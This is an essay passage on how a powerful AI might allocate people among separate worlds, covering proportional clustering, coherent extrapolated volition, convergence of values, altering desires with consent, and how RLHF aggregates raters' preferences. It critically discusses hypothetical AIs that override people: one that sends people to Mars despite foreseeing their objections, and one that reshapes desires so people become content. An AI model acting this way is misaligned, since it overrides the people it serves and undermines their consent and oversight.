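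The forty are a blocking group even though their departure lowers total welfare. An AI could keep them without force. If each of the sixty gave up half a point a year, each of the forty could receive 0.75 for staying, and everybody would be better off than after a split. But people might then threaten to leave just to receive the points, as with the moral trades in the last section.

### Who may claim a world

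Even with the best number of worlds, someone must still decide who gets them. An AI that minimised the total loss might give a world to a few people with extreme desires and crowd everyone else together. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) offers a different standard for choosing a limited number of centres to represent a set of points. We can treat the points as people's desires and the centres as worlds. If there are N worlds, any group that makes up at least 1/N of the population may claim one. The choice of worlds is proportional if no such group could name another world that every member would prefer to their favourite among those chosen.

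Suppose there are three worlds for 100 people, so that any 34 can claim one. Two groups of 49 want somewhat different things, and each of two hermits has desires extremely far from everyone else's. If the hermits' desires are far enough away, total loss is smallest when each hermit gets a world and the other 98 people share the third. But then at least one group of 49 would rather have its own world. A proportional choice gives each group of 49 a world and leaves one for the hermits, which can suit only one of them. The difference in total loss between these two choices grows as the hermits' desires get further away, and *Proportionally Fair Clustering* shows that it has no upper limit.

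The proportional choice seems fairer here, and it gives people less reason to exaggerate, because a hermit gains no claim by describing a shared world as agony. But it gives small groups no claim unless there are many worlds. In the earlier example of sixty people and forty, the forty have no claim when there are two worlds, because they would need fifty people, but they have one when there are three. A language with 800,000 speakers represents one ten-thousandth of humanity, so its speakers can be sure of a world only if there are at least 10,000 worlds.

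Even large groups cannot always get everything this rule entitles them to. Suppose Eve, Fay and Gwen belong to a population of six with three worlds, so any two people can claim one. The other three want quite different things and have their own possible worlds, at the same distances from their desires as in this table.

| Distance from what she wants | World X | World Y | World Z |
|---|---|---|---|
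| Eve | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fay | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gwen | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With three worlds for two trios, one trio, say Eve's, gets at most one. If the AI builds X, Fay and Gwen would both halve their distance by having Z instead. If it builds Z, Eve and Fay would halve theirs with Y, and if it builds Y, Eve and Gwen would halve theirs with X. So no choice is proportional, and no rule can guarantee better than this factor of 2.

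A simple procedure comes close to that limit. It represents every possible world as a point among the people's desires and grows circles around all the points at the same speed.

1. When a circle contains 1/N of the population, all of them still without a world, the AI builds that world and places them in it.
2. The circles of worlds that exist keep growing, and they take in any unplaced person they reach.
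3. The procedure ends when everyone has a place. It never needs more than N worlds, since each one starts with 1/N of the population.

After this, no group entitled to a world can find another that would divide every member's distance by more than about 2.41. Suppose a group wants a new world, Y, and its furthest member is at distance r from Y. When Y's circle reached that size, the AI would have built Y unless it had already placed someone from the group, say Ben, in a world no more than r away from him. If Ben is at distance c from Y, moving there divides his distance by at most r/c. The furthest member is at most r + c + r from Ben's world, so moving divides that person's distance by at most 2 + c/r. As c increases, the first limit falls and the second rises. They are equal at 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so at least one of the two people can't gain by more than that factor.

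*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) objects that the 2019 condition does not guarantee several worlds to a group large enough for several. It discusses a cluster of 10,000 people far from some much smaller clusters. On one view, a fair choice of eleven centres would give the big cluster ten and leave one for all the small clusters. That makes sense for seats in a parliament, where ten seats carry more power than one, but less sense for worlds. If the 10,000 people want almost the same thing and one world has room for them, they don't need the other nine, which the small clusters could use.

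### Forty desires and a million worlds

People differ in more than one desire, and the number of worlds they need rises very quickly as a result. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved a limit on how accurately a fixed number of standard messages can represent a varied signal. If we treat people as the signals and worlds as the messages, the same mathematics limits how well N worlds can fit people. Shannon was concerned with communication, so the application to desires is only as good as its assumptions. These are that people have d independent desires, that each follows a bell curve of the same width, and that loss is squared distance. To reduce the average loss to a fraction f of what it would be in one shared world, the AI then needs at least

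N = (1/f)^(d/2)

worlds. Halving the loss takes at least 2^(d/2).

The reason is geometric. When d is large, nearly everyone lies at a distance of about √d from the average person. To halve the squared loss, most people need a world within about √(d/2), which is smaller by a factor of √2. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by that factor shrinks its volume by a factor of (√2)^d, or 2^(d/2), so it takes at least 2^(d/2) small balls to cover the large one.

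| Independent desires | Worlds needed to halve the loss | To cut it by three-quarters | To cut it by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 40 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | 10²⁰ |

These numbers are minimums, and the true ones are often higher. With one desire, for example, the best two worlds remove only 64 per cent of the loss, so cutting it by three-quarters takes three worlds. The last two entries for forty desires exceed the number of people alive, so the AI would do better to give each person their own world.

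A few large groups therefore help very little when people differ in many independent ways, however the AI draws the boundaries. With forty independent desires, two worlds can remove at most 3.4 per cent of the loss, and 1,000 worlds can remove at most about 29 per cent. Two groups removed 6 per cent in the earlier example of forty desires because the difference between the groups linked the desires to one another. The obvious way to sort people is by whether they are above or below average on one desire after another, but this falls far short of the theoretical limit. To halve the loss this way, the AI has to sort by 32 of the forty desires, which makes 4.3 billion worlds.

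Real desires are correlated, which reduces the number of worlds needed. If forty desires reflected only ten underlying tastes, the minimum number of worlds for halving the loss would fall from a million to 32. If they reflected five, the number of Big Five personality traits, it would fall to six. But people who share a broad taste may still differ in narrower ways, as extraverts do, so a short list of tastes may make people seem easier to group than they are.

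Counting how many worlds people need without considering their relationships would repeat the mistake of the AI on Mars. If eight billion people were divided among a million worlds, each world would have about 8,000 inhabitants, enough for a small town. But if the worlds were equally popular and partners' desires were no more alike than strangers', only about one couple in a million would be assigned to the same world. With five worlds, it would be one in five. Couples and friends usually have more in common than strangers, so the true figures would be higher, but most people would still have to choose between the world that fits them and the people they love.

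People can avoid part of the problem by belonging to several communities at once. Alexander's practical suggestion is similar. He doesn't expect anyone to find an archipelago, but he sees people forming subcultures, many of them online, and says he spends more time with various Finns, Britons and Australians than with his next-door neighbours. Suppose each of forty desires has two communities, one for people above the average and one for people below it, and everyone joins the forty that suit them. That takes 80 communities and removes 64 per cent of the loss. Sorting people the same way into separate worlds would take one world for every combination, or 1.1 trillion worlds.

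This works for chess, worship, languages and most kinds of conversation, because a person can do one in the morning and another in the evening with different people. It doesn't work for noise at night, the climate or laws, because choosing where to live settles all of them at once. An AI could leave the first group of desires to overlapping communities and count only the second when deciding how many worlds to build. If the second group contained four independent desires, halving the loss would take at least four worlds. A couple who disagreed about motorboats could still belong to the same choir.

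## Would the conflicts disappear if people reflected, or if their desires were changed?

The woman who wants nobody to race motorboats anywhere thinks racing is cruel to fish. If the AI can show her that the fish don't notice, that conflict ends. If it finds that the fish suffer badly, some of the racers may give up racing. Other conflicts seem harder to resolve this way, since Adam and Ben can learn everything there is to know and still both want to live with Clara.

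### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very capable AI should act on people's extrapolated volition instead of their present wishes. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him.

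Most choices need more than one missing fact, so the AI predicts what people would want if they

- knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- thought faster, so that they noticed in a moment what would now take them a week;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had grown up farther together, since people change one another's minds, and a prediction of each person alone in a padded cell would miss this.

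The third condition matters when people have desires they reject. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims his reason is that Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. The AI then leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky names three things that make such predictions less trustworthy. Spread means that Fred might come to want any of several different things. Muddle means that his wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain both if he got a banana and if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wishes to Fred as he is now.

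The philosopher David Sobel had already identified a problem with theories of this kind in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To judge which of two lives is better for her, a woman would have to know what each is like to live. But the experience of some lives depends on not knowing others. If she remembers a hundred other ways of living, she cannot experience a strict religious community as a member who has never known anything else does. She could forget each life before living the next, but then she would never remember them all at once. Her standards may also change with each life she tries.

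Sobel's objection matters little in the case of the boxes, but much more when someone is choosing a whole way of life. An AI that builds worlds would most need to know about that kind of choice, and there may be no single informed version of the person for it to consult.

### Where the informed selves disagree

"Coherent" means that many extrapolated people agree strongly, that their wishes are clear and stable, and that few others strongly disagree. So a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can grasp today, the AI should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with it. Yudkowsky soon came to regard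 these rules as provisional.

Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If the predictions are too chaotic to use, it calls a programmer or shuts down safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, has the AI act only to the extent that most existing people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but agree much less about what should happen instead.

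An AI of this kind would probably not have sent anyone to Mars, because it would treat a predictable objection as a reason to stop. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The AI in his story foresaw people's objections and went ahead anyway.

The proposal is better at avoiding outcomes that almost everyone would hate than at settling disputes. If fifty people still want silence after reflection and fifty still want boats, the AI can dig a second lake, since hardly anyone would object. If it can't dig one, leaving the options open lets the boaters keep racing, so the others don't get the silence they want.

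Yudkowsky intended the AI to run the world this way only temporarily. Its first job was to work out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He therefore rejected giving each person's volition its own sphere from the start, because the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as a person and how people may affect one another. Humanity could still choose separate spheres later. He also worried that an AI following only a six-month-old's own volition might turn the baby into something other than an adult human, since the baby has no wish to become one. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) nevertheless suggests using extrapolated volitions to give individuals separate utopias.

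Yudkowsky admits that the collective route has a serious danger of its own. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people would turn out kind when extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might agree that anyone may do anything with their own computing power, including torturing conscious beings they have created. He refuses to write in a right that would prevent this, because he expects that he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but this would protect the victims only if the judge belonged to the kind 20 per cent.

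### Are human minds alike enough?

People are more likely to agree after reflection if their minds are similar. Yudkowsky gave a biological reason to think they are in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). An eye or an emotion depends on many genes working together. Suppose one such adaptation needs six genes, and 10 per cent of people carry each of them. Then only one person in a million has all six, so natural selection has almost no chance to favour the adaptation. Complex adaptations can evolve only in steps, with each gene becoming nearly universal before others come to depend on it. So everyone should have roughly the same complex adaptations, apart from small variations and defects. The psychologists Tooby and Cosmides had likewise argued in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990) that evolution explains both a universal human nature and the genetic uniqueness of each person.

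Yudkowsky's one exception is sex. Neither males nor females can drive the other to extinction, so a genetic switch between two designs can last indefinitely. Men and women can therefore have different emotional machinery wherever selection pushed them in opposite directions. Where it didn't, selection on one sex also changes the other, which is why men have nipples.

This explains why, in 2009, he treats the sexes as the two natural groups. But the exception only means that the sexes can differ, not that they differ by much. Even for sex drive, as we saw, about four-fifths of the variation lies within each sex. Readers of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* also questioned whether sex is the only exception. Some traits help only while they are rare, so several types can persist side by side. One reader suspected that personalities work like this.

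Reflection could make two rivals exactly alike without making them any less opposed. Two thermostats of the same design will work against each other in the same room if one is set to 15 degrees and the other to 25. Some shared emotions also cause conflict, such as sexual jealousy, which is one of Yudkowsky's own examples of a human universal. Phil Goetz made this kind of point in a 2010 LessWrong post, "Human values differ as much as values can differ". Everybody may want high status for themselves, for example, but as we saw, not everyone can have it. Goetz's title goes too far, since Adam and Ben both want Clara to be alive and well.

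### Small differences and strong optimisation

Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile. If an AI kept everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, it might replay one excellent experience for ever, and he would consider that future worthless. He says the same of a future without consciousness or contact with reality. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what follows if differences between people's values can have the same effect.

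1. Two goals can agree about ordinary choices and disagree about extreme ones. Most moral views favour giving to charity, but one view taken to its limit fills the universe with bliss and another fills it with prayer.
2. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond ordinary choices, so it finds the worlds where the goals disagree.
3. The argument does not specify how different the goals must be. It applies to an AI that wants only paperclips, but nothing so far stops it from applying to a neighbour.
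4. People do differ on the very points Yudkowsky names. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine.
5. Reflection might bring them together, but nobody has shown that it would. Human minds are untidy collections of impulses, and on Yudkowsky's own view reality corrects false beliefs without correcting goals.
6. So any two people may be to each other roughly what the paperclip AI is to both.

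The same problem arises with smaller differences in values. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would also ruin each other's universes. Someone who falls in love or reads a moving book may no longer quite share the values they had that morning. The readers who went from a planet for each sex to a planet for each person had reasoned similarly, and Carlsmith goes one step further, to a separate dictator for each moment of a life.

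Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and the second step seems the weakest. Suppose Ann's and Bob's scores for possible worlds follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If Ann picks her favourite out of a million random worlds, it will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations better than average for her and about 4.4 for Bob. Bob loses only a tenth of the gain he could have had, and searching a billion worlds instead doesn't change that fraction. The second step therefore holds only if the correlation breaks down among extreme worlds. That may well happen, as with bliss and prayer, but someone has to show it for the particular values in question. Carlsmith says this part of the argument needs more work.

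A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values is bad for everyone already here, ordinary population growth should be bad for us too, yet few people would be better off on an Earth with a tenth as many others. This is a good reply to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves. It is less reassuring about a single agent that controls everything, since population growth does not normally produce one. Carlsmith thinks the danger comes largely from that concentration of power. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because no one has the power to shape the universe alone.

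### Enough for everyone

Abundance helps if desires saturate, so that each extra resource satisfies them less. Suppose Ann and Bob share a billion planets, and a person with r planets gets welfare of r/(r + 1). Ninety-nine planets give 0.99 out of a possible 1, so an equal split gives both almost everything they could want, however much their tastes differ. If welfare rises in proportion to the number of planets, each gets only half the welfare they would get from having all of them.

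Caring about others helps even when one person's desires never saturate. Suppose Ann controls all the planets, and each one she fills with her favourite kind of life is worth a billionth of a point to her. She will give Bob a planet if his having a good life is worth more than that to her. She must care about his life going well by his standards, though she doesn't have to share his values. If she cares only about his pleasure, she may give him a planet with an experience machine on it.

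Wealth does not necessarily make people generous, because some desires take ever more resources to satisfy. Someone may want galaxies as collector's items, or a thousand happy copies of themselves rather than one. The Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. Carlsmith notes that if people would be safe for one another when limited resources could satisfy their desires, an AI with such desires might be safe too.

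### The 2025 debate over convergence

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that essay as part of a series for Forethought, a research organisation. In an earlier essay in the series, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they ask how good the future will be compared with the best one humanity could realistically reach. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best. They define these fractions using gambles, as Harsanyi did. A future has half the value of the best if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and human extinction.

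One test case is a "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and at peace. It sounds mostly great, but these people might mistreat conscious computer programs, or most of the possible value might lie in distant galaxies that they never settled. If value rises in proportion to the resources used well, settling only the Milky Way captures about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

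Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be like a product of several factors, so that one bad factor ruins the whole. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and their figures correspond to five factors. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future in the top one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that much.

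It would not matter that few futures are very good if everyone came to want the same one of them, but the second essay argues that this is unlikely. People agree today that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who value only pleasure will start to want different things from people who value getting what they want. Some of today's agreement also comes from people conforming to avoid trouble. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy after heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

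People also haven't reflected for very long. Forethought compares reflection to a walk in which everyone starts from the same spot. If two people's directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres but almost 3 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. A superintelligent adviser might speed up everyone's reflection without leading them to the same conclusions.

If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, careful people might all converge on them. But the truth might be so strange that they would decline to act on it, as a man might still buy his partner a birthday present even if he knew that a million years of thought would persuade him not to. If there are no such facts, Forethought sees little reason for different people to settle every open question the same way.

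Coherent extrapolated volition depends on people's desires converging when they reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that either almost no convergence or convergence among many kinds of mind is more plausible than the common expectation that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. They argue that humans are only roughly alike, and that their shared preferences are too vague to single out one best use of a galaxy. An argument or experience strong enough to do so should move other minds too. This seems right for a goal that specific, but ordinary human similarity may be enough for agreement on broader goals, such as a world without torture or early death.

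The two authors place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is below 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments for trade and partial agreement raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These figures are one philosopher's judgments and were not calculated.

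*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction, though such futures are easy to imagine. Including them would lower the average further. The *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse took readers' questions, raises a different worry. Saying that a future has a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one makes it sound bleak, although it could be wonderful for everyone in it. Stephen could have a long and happy life with Helen in such a future. Much of the disagreement about convergence concerns what to do with the galaxies, and resolving all of it could still leave open whether Helen wants to stay.

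### Adjusting desires instead of worlds

If people's desires still conflict after reflection, the AI could change those desires directly. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky bets on small changes to the desires of both sexes. The programmer in his story forbade such changes.

The earlier example of five men and five women shows how much a small change in desires could reduce conflict. The men want sex 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 times a week, and the women want it 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 times.

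| What the AI changes | People changed | Total change | Average gap in the best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Every man down by 0.4, every woman up by 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Two men from 3 to 2, two women from 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two men from 3 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two women from 1 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Nudging each sex as a group makes the averages equal but hardly helps anyone, because it also changes people who already had a match. The same total amount of change removes the whole problem if the AI applies it to the right individuals. So Yudkowsky's bet is plausible for a single desire, but the AI should choose whom to nudge person by person rather than by sex.

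The solutions in the last three rows all end the conflict completely and differ only in who has to change. A couple may agree that one of them should change but disagree about which one. The AI has then replaced a conflict over sex with a conflict over whose desires should change. Moving both partners' desires to a midpoint seems fair, unless one partner cares much more about staying the same.

### Consent

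A couple who both ask the AI to bring their sex drives closer together want what many couples already attempt with therapy or medicine. It is hard to see why the AI should refuse if they understand the change and can reverse it. A man who agrees only because his wife will otherwise leave is under pressure, but so are people who move house or give up smoking for a marriage. It would be worse if the AI had created the pressure, for example by offering his wife a better partner.

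An example in *Interpersonal Entanglement* shows why reversibility matters. A friend of Yudkowsky's wanted to spend a million years with artificial lovers. When told he would get bored, he said he would modify his brain so that he didn't. Two years later he no longer wanted any of it. If an AI had granted both wishes at once, he would have lost the boredom that could have made him realize his mistake, and he might have been content for the full million years.

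His contentment would be poor evidence that the AI had chosen well, because an AI that can change desires can also make people glad that it did. Consent beforehand counts for more, but the person consenting doesn't yet know what the new desire is like. Small, temporary changes would let people find out while they could still object.

### Learning to want less

People's desires also change without anyone altering their brains. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that adjust to what people can get. He asked why a good society should be measured by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have adjusted in this way. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

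In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they seemed to feel no anger about it. An AI that measured only satisfied desires might have left them as they were. Nussbaum would instead ask what people are able to do and be, including whether they can eat well, learn and live without violence. A critic could object that this lets outsiders overrule people who truly prefer a harder life. Nussbaum answers that the standard protects options without forcing anyone to use them, since a person with plenty of food can still choose to fast.

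By this standard, the AI on Mars fails Stephen even if he grows to love his new life, because he cannot go to Helen. The standard is less helpful when two people's options conflict, since Stephen has the option of living with Helen only while she is willing.

### Has the AI satisfied anyone?

An AI can better match people's worlds to their desires by changing either the worlds or the desires. When people had forty independent desires, it took at least a million worlds to halve the loss. If the AI is allowed to change desires, it can build one world, make everyone want exactly that world, and bring the loss to zero. It could also bring the loss to zero without improving anything, by making people want the world they already have. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people could do this to themselves and their children, and end up delighted with circumstances far worse than they might have had.

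The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone giving you a free lifetime supply of a drug that makes you strongly want another dose every morning. You would have thousands more satisfied desires, but few people think your life would be better. This suggests that an AI doesn't help people by creating a desire just to satisfy it. It should judge its success by how well it satisfies desires it didn't create for that purpose.

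One simple rule would count only the desires people had before the AI began. But then a boy's wish to be a pirate would still count after he had outgrown it. A better rule would also count changes in desire that people wanted or would have welcomed beforehand, including changes through argument, friendship and experience. Working out what people would have welcomed requires extrapolated volition again, and it is still uncertain which informed version of a person to ask.

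Such a rule is still needed even if directly altering minds is banned. The AI on Mars never altered Stephen's brain, yet it expected him to be much happier before long, which could hardly happen unless he came to miss Helen less. If it had asked him first, he would have chosen to keep wanting her. By contrast, the couple who ask for help with their sex drives want the change before it happens and, if it works, will be glad of it afterwards.

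## Do AI systems trained on many people's choices serve each of them?

Companies already train chatbots on the choices of thousands of people who disagree with one another. The usual method combines these choices into a single score, much as a value maximiser ranks worlds by one number. This weighs some people's wishes against others', even if nobody at the company decided how much each person's should count.

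### How thousands of choices become one score

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its basic form it has three steps.

1. A chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person, the rater, picks the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score. If answer a scores r(a) and answer b scores r(b), it predicts that a rater will pick a with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))). A lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two means 88 per cent.
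3. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually without letting it drift far from how it wrote before.

The reward model is trained on questions, answers and raters' choices, with no record of who made each choice. If two-thirds of raters always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, the data look the same as if one person had made every choice and picked the short answer two times in three. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user".

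*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) worked out what the mythical user wants. It proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons with other answers that each one wins. When raters see every pair equally often, this follows because the best-fitting scores must correctly predict how often each answer wins. Otherwise, raising or lowering an answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share of wins, so the answers with higher scores won more often.

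The paper's example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families. Suppose there are 80 well-off students and 20 poor ones, each student always picks the answer worth more to them, and the answers are worth the following amounts.

| Answer about | Worth to each of the 80 | Worth to each of the 20 | Average worth | Comparisons won |
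|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Grants | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 20% |

The answer about grants is worth most on average, but the reward model ranks it last. The chatbot therefore learns to talk about essays, so each well-off student gains 2 points and each poor student loses 9. Like the rankings in Arrow's theorem, the students' choices don't show how much each answer matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of such choices cannot always reveal which answer is worth most on average.

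But the Borda count can reject the answer that a majority prefers. Suppose sixty raters rank three answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. But B wins 70 per cent because everyone prefers it to C, so the Borda count puts B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known defect of the rule, although here it helps the minority. If the company had never shown anyone C, A would have come first, so whoever picks the answers that raters compare also influences which one wins.

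Raters can also influence the ranking by lying. If the sixty pretend to rank B last, B's share of wins falls to 40 per cent and A comes first.

### How much welfare can get lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average worth to the average worth of the policy that training produces. They put the worth of every answer between 0 and 1 and assume that raters choose somewhat randomly. A number β measures how closely raters' choices follow what an answer is worth to them. When β is 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time, and over one worth 0.8 about 73 per cent of the time.

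If each rater makes only one choice, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

That is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent. Perfectly consistent raters show only which answer they prefer, not by how much. When a rater wavers between two answers, her choices also show that she values them about equally.

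Standard training does worse than this minimum. For large β, its worst case is at least twice as bad and can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum. It looks for a random mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head choices.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the college example, the best average is 4.4 and training produces an average of 4.2, a ratio of only 1.05. But poor students get 1 instead of 10, so a company could come close to the best average and still fail the people who need the chatbot most.

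### Serving the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences, and proposed an early remedy that uses several. Their procedure estimates which group each rater belongs to, fits a reward model to each group, uses those models to improve the estimates, and repeats. It then trains one chatbot to make the lowest group's score as high as possible, which is the maximin rule again. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a model with seven billion parameters, both small by today's standards.

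In the college example, the chatbot would discuss grants about 36 per cent of the time and essays otherwise. Each student would then get 4.3 on average. That is a large gain for the poor students, but every student would still sometimes get the wrong answer. If the chatbot knew who was asking, it could tell the poor students about grants and the others about essays, and the average would rise to 6. *MPO* (2025) also criticizes the maximin method on practical grounds, because training several reward models takes a lot of computation and balancing them against one another makes training unstable.

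### One model for each group

A chatbot with information about its users can give them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a method that accounts for every group a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap, and needs only one choice from each person. The paper tests the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, plus one group containing everybody.

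For the worst-off group, the best single mixture of coffees was worth 1.08 times what the new method delivered, 1.12 times what serving the four coffees at random delivered, and 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered. Nash learning, which learns what the whole population likes and serves everybody the same mixture, was therefore worse for the worst-off group than serving coffees at random.

Brodkey and colleagues compare their method with the best mixture for each group, not with each person's favourite coffee. They prove that the method comes close to the ideal when a group's members share a favourite. The guarantee weakens as members disagree, which was also a problem for group worlds.

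Companies can also let an algorithm find the groups. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), models predicted people's film choices better with more than one cluster of users, but random clusters gave no improvement. The benefit can be tiny when there is little data. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 raters into two clusters. A single model for all 21 predicted 52.1 per cent of choices correctly, and the two cluster models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent, all barely better than chance.

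### One model for each person

A separate reward model for every user sounds extravagant, but most methods share nearly everything between users. Barreto, Dumoulin and Mao (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat a person's score for an answer as a weighted sum,

r(answer) = w₁f₁(answer) + w₂f₂(answer) + …

The features f, which might measure something like brevity or warmth, are the same for everybody. Only the weights w differ from person to person, so the system can learn a newcomer's tastes from a few choices. The benefit grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) relies on this kind of efficiency when it argues that tailoring a system to each person is practical even for billions of users.

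*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. Training a separate model on each person's own choices worked well, and a method that also learned from other people's choices was up to 6 per cent better. When users hardly disagreed, personalization made little difference.

One simulated user in the tests agreed with the majority only a third of the time. A shared model failed this user, a separate model served them well, and the method with the best average result was only partly successful. Learning from other people can therefore help most users while shifting the model's answers to an unusual user towards what the majority prefers. Tailoring also made the models worse for everyone, lowering scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent. But two of the three datasets were simulated and the third covered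 only five people, so these results are weak evidence of what real users would experience.

### Clusters and individuals on the same data

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) offer the clearest direct comparison of individual and shared descriptions of people's values. They had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of that person's values, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. They then tried assigning each person one of only two, four or eight shared descriptions.

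Two descriptions kept 60 per cent of the useful information in people's past ratings in a large dataset about toxic conversations, and 51 per cent in one about American political opinions. Eight descriptions did roughly as well as one for each person. In two other datasets, about hate speech and moral judgments, clusters did much less well, though they kept at least 20 per cent. It is unclear whether the people in those two datasets differ in more ways or the method missed the right clusters.

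Two clusters worked well, which suggests that people's judgments of toxicity, at least, depend on far fewer underlying tastes than the forty independent desires in the earlier example.

A newer result is more discouraging for individual models. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part that everybody shares and a part that is that person's own. In a dataset called Community Alignment, the new model predicted 67 per cent of choices, compared with 64 per cent for an ordinary reward model, but switching off the personal part made no measurable difference. The personal part didn't improve predictions even for people who had made more than 200 choices, and when the system had only five choices from a new user, adapting to those choices made its predictions slightly worse. The results for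 a second dataset, PRISM, were similar.

While checking an earlier method, they also found that its accuracy of about 98 per cent came from a mistake. The software had put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so a model could identify them without any information about people's preferences. After the correction, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent.

Their result doesn't rule out individual preferences. When the researchers planted strong artificial preferences in the PRISM data, the method found them and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, but it could have missed preferences that were weaker or that its reward model did not represent well. *P-GenRM* (2026) did better on PRISM by inferring a persona for each user, with about 65 per cent correct, but Eldagla and colleagues reached 63 per cent there with one direction for everybody. The two tests were set up differently,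 so the two-point gap may not mean much.

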